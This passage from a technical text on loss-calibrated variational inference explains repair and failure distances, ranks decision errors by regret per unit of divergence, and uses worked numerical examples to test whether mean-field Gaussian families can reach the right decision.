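where kl is the KL divergence between two distributions over two outcomes. It is 0.020 for η₀ = 0.4 and 0.51 for η₀ = 0.1. If the label under q₀ is wrong, this is the repair distance, and if it is right, it is the failure distance. When the tolerance is large enough to make both labels acceptable, failure is impossible.

For the doctor with a threshold of 0.05, the corresponding distance is kl(0.05 || η₀). The patient whose approximate probability was 0.03 and exact probability 0.08 has a repair distance of only 0.006. The patient whose approximate probability was 0.80 and exact probability 0.60 has a failure distance of 1.34. An ordinary divergence between the approximate and exact predictions ranked the second error as worse, but a very small change in the approximate probability would correct the first decision, and only a large one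 would make the second decision wrong.

Like checking adequacy, however, calculating the distances requires the exact posterior, and whoever has that has no need to repair q₀.

### Ranking errors by the regret they cause

When a decision consists of several continuous quantities, errors in some directions matter more than in others. Plummer describes this with two matrices. The matrix G measures how quickly regret rises as the decision moves away from the best one, so that a small error v has a regret of about ½vᵀGv. The matrix J measures how much information it takes to move the decision under q₀, so that moving it by v requires a divergence of at least about ½vᵀJv. The directions that matter most solve

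Gv = γJv

where γ is the regret per unit of divergence. If q₀ can be off by a divergence of ρ, an error in direction v can cause a regret of up to about γρ. A direction matters at tolerance ε only if γρ exceeds ε, and the number of such directions is the effective dimension of the decision problem.

Suppose a user estimates two independent quantities under weighted squared error. The first has a weight of 10 and a variance of 0.01 under q₀, and the second has a weight of 1 and a variance of 1. For each quantity, γ is twice the weight times the variance, so γ is 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. With ρ = 0.1, the possible regrets are 0.02 and 0.2. Only the second exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, even though an error of the same size in the first quantity would produce ten times the loss.

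Errors in q₀ affect this ranking, because J comes from q₀, not the posterior. In the two-weight example, the mean-field variance of the sum is a tenth of the true variance, so a user estimating the sum would calculate a γ ten times too small and might dismiss the direction in which the approximation is most overconfident. G depends on the posterior and also has to be estimated in practice, and Plummer leaves the effect of such estimation errors to future work.

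### Whether the family can reach the right decision

Some variational families cannot move a decision in the direction that matters. In Plummer's main example, θ₁ and θ₂ are independent under q₀, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The user must estimate the averages of θ₁², θ₂² and √2 θ₁θ₂ under squared error. The first two errors have weight 1, and the third has weight ω, which is at most 1. The values of γ are 4, 4 and 4ω. A mean-field Gaussian with means fixed at zero can change the first two averages by changing its variances, but its average of θ₁θ₂ is always zero because it does not allow correlation.

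An error of divergence ρ can therefore leave a regret of about 4ωρ that no member of the variational family removes. With ρ = 0.05, the regret is about 0.2 for ω = 1 and 0.05 for ω = 0.25. If the tolerance is 0.05, the family is adequate for ω = 0.25 but not for ω = 1, even though the posterior and the family are the same in both cases.

The same mean-field Gaussian family can reach the right decision for a different task by distorting a variance. Suppose the user needs only the average of θ₁θ₂ + α(θ₁² − 1), with α = 0.71, and the posterior has variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The right answer is 0.3, which the family can produce by raising the variance of θ₁ from 1 to about 1.42. For small changes of this kind, the adjustment requires twice the divergence that it would with an unrestricted distribution. Another user who took the variance of θ₁ from the same q would get about 1.42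 instead of 1.

A comparison with four coefficients shows why KL divergence is a poor guide to choosing an approximating family. In the posterior, the first two coefficients have a correlation of 0.70, and the last two have a correlation of 0.35. Three Gaussian approximations fix all variances at 1. One keeps only the first correlation, one keeps only the second, and one keeps neither. For each pair, the user estimates the average of half the squared sum of the two coefficients, again under squared error.

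| Correlation kept | KL(q \|\| p) | Regret for the first pair | Regret for the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair only | 0.0743 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Second pair only | 0.6241 | 0.4900 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.6984 | 0.4900 | 0.1225 |

The second approximation is the better choice for someone who needs only the estimate for the second pair, even though its KL divergence is more than eight times that of the first.

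It is therefore worth checking the variational family before choosing an objective. With the variances fixed at 1, an approximation without the second correlation has a regret of 0.1225 for the second pair, whether the user maximises the ELBO or a loss-calibrated bound. If the variances of that pair are free, ordinary variational inference lowers them to 0.88 and the regret rises to 0.22. Setting them to 1.35 removes the regret but raises the divergence from 0.07 to 0.17. A better objective could therefore help only when the variances are free.

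The same check separates two earlier failures. A single Gaussian could lead the power-plant operator to the right decision, so a different objective could in principle have fixed that problem. But the limit Foong and colleagues proved on uncertainty between clusters of data applies to every member of the one-layer mean-field family, so calibration could add the missing uncertainty only by making the predictions at the data worse.

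Plummer's test of coverage checks only small changes around q₀, so it can miss solutions farther away. If the means in the main example are free, a mean-field Gaussian with means of 0.55 and variances of 0.7 matches all three averages for a correlation of 0.3. The test at q₀ misses this solution because small shifts in the two means hardly change the average of θ₁θ₂. Even when a family contains a good solution, the optimiser may not find it.

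### Decisions that jump between classes

The matrices G and J apply only when the decision changes smoothly with the approximation. A choice of diagnosis or pixel label instead stays the same until a probability crosses a threshold, then jumps. The repair and failure distances still apply to such choices, as the two-class formula shows, but the ranking of directions and the measure of coverage do not. The smoothness condition excludes most of the tasks on which researchers have tested loss-calibrated neural networks, but not tasks such as choosing a stock level or predicting how often someone listens to an artist.

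One way round this is to treat the reported probabilities as the decision and score them with a rule that rewards reporting the probabilities one believes. Plummer shows that the theory then applies, with the scoring rule determining G. But common scoring rules don't depend on the treatment threshold. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, penalises an error of 0.05 equally whether or not it moves the probability across the threshold.

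Sudden jumps between decisions also make guarantees harder to obtain for predictors without a posterior. In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study how many samples it takes to check that predicted losses match actual ones on average when people act on the predictions. If people always take the decision that looks best, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features needed to describe the losses. If the probability of each decision instead varies smoothly with its predicted loss, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of features.
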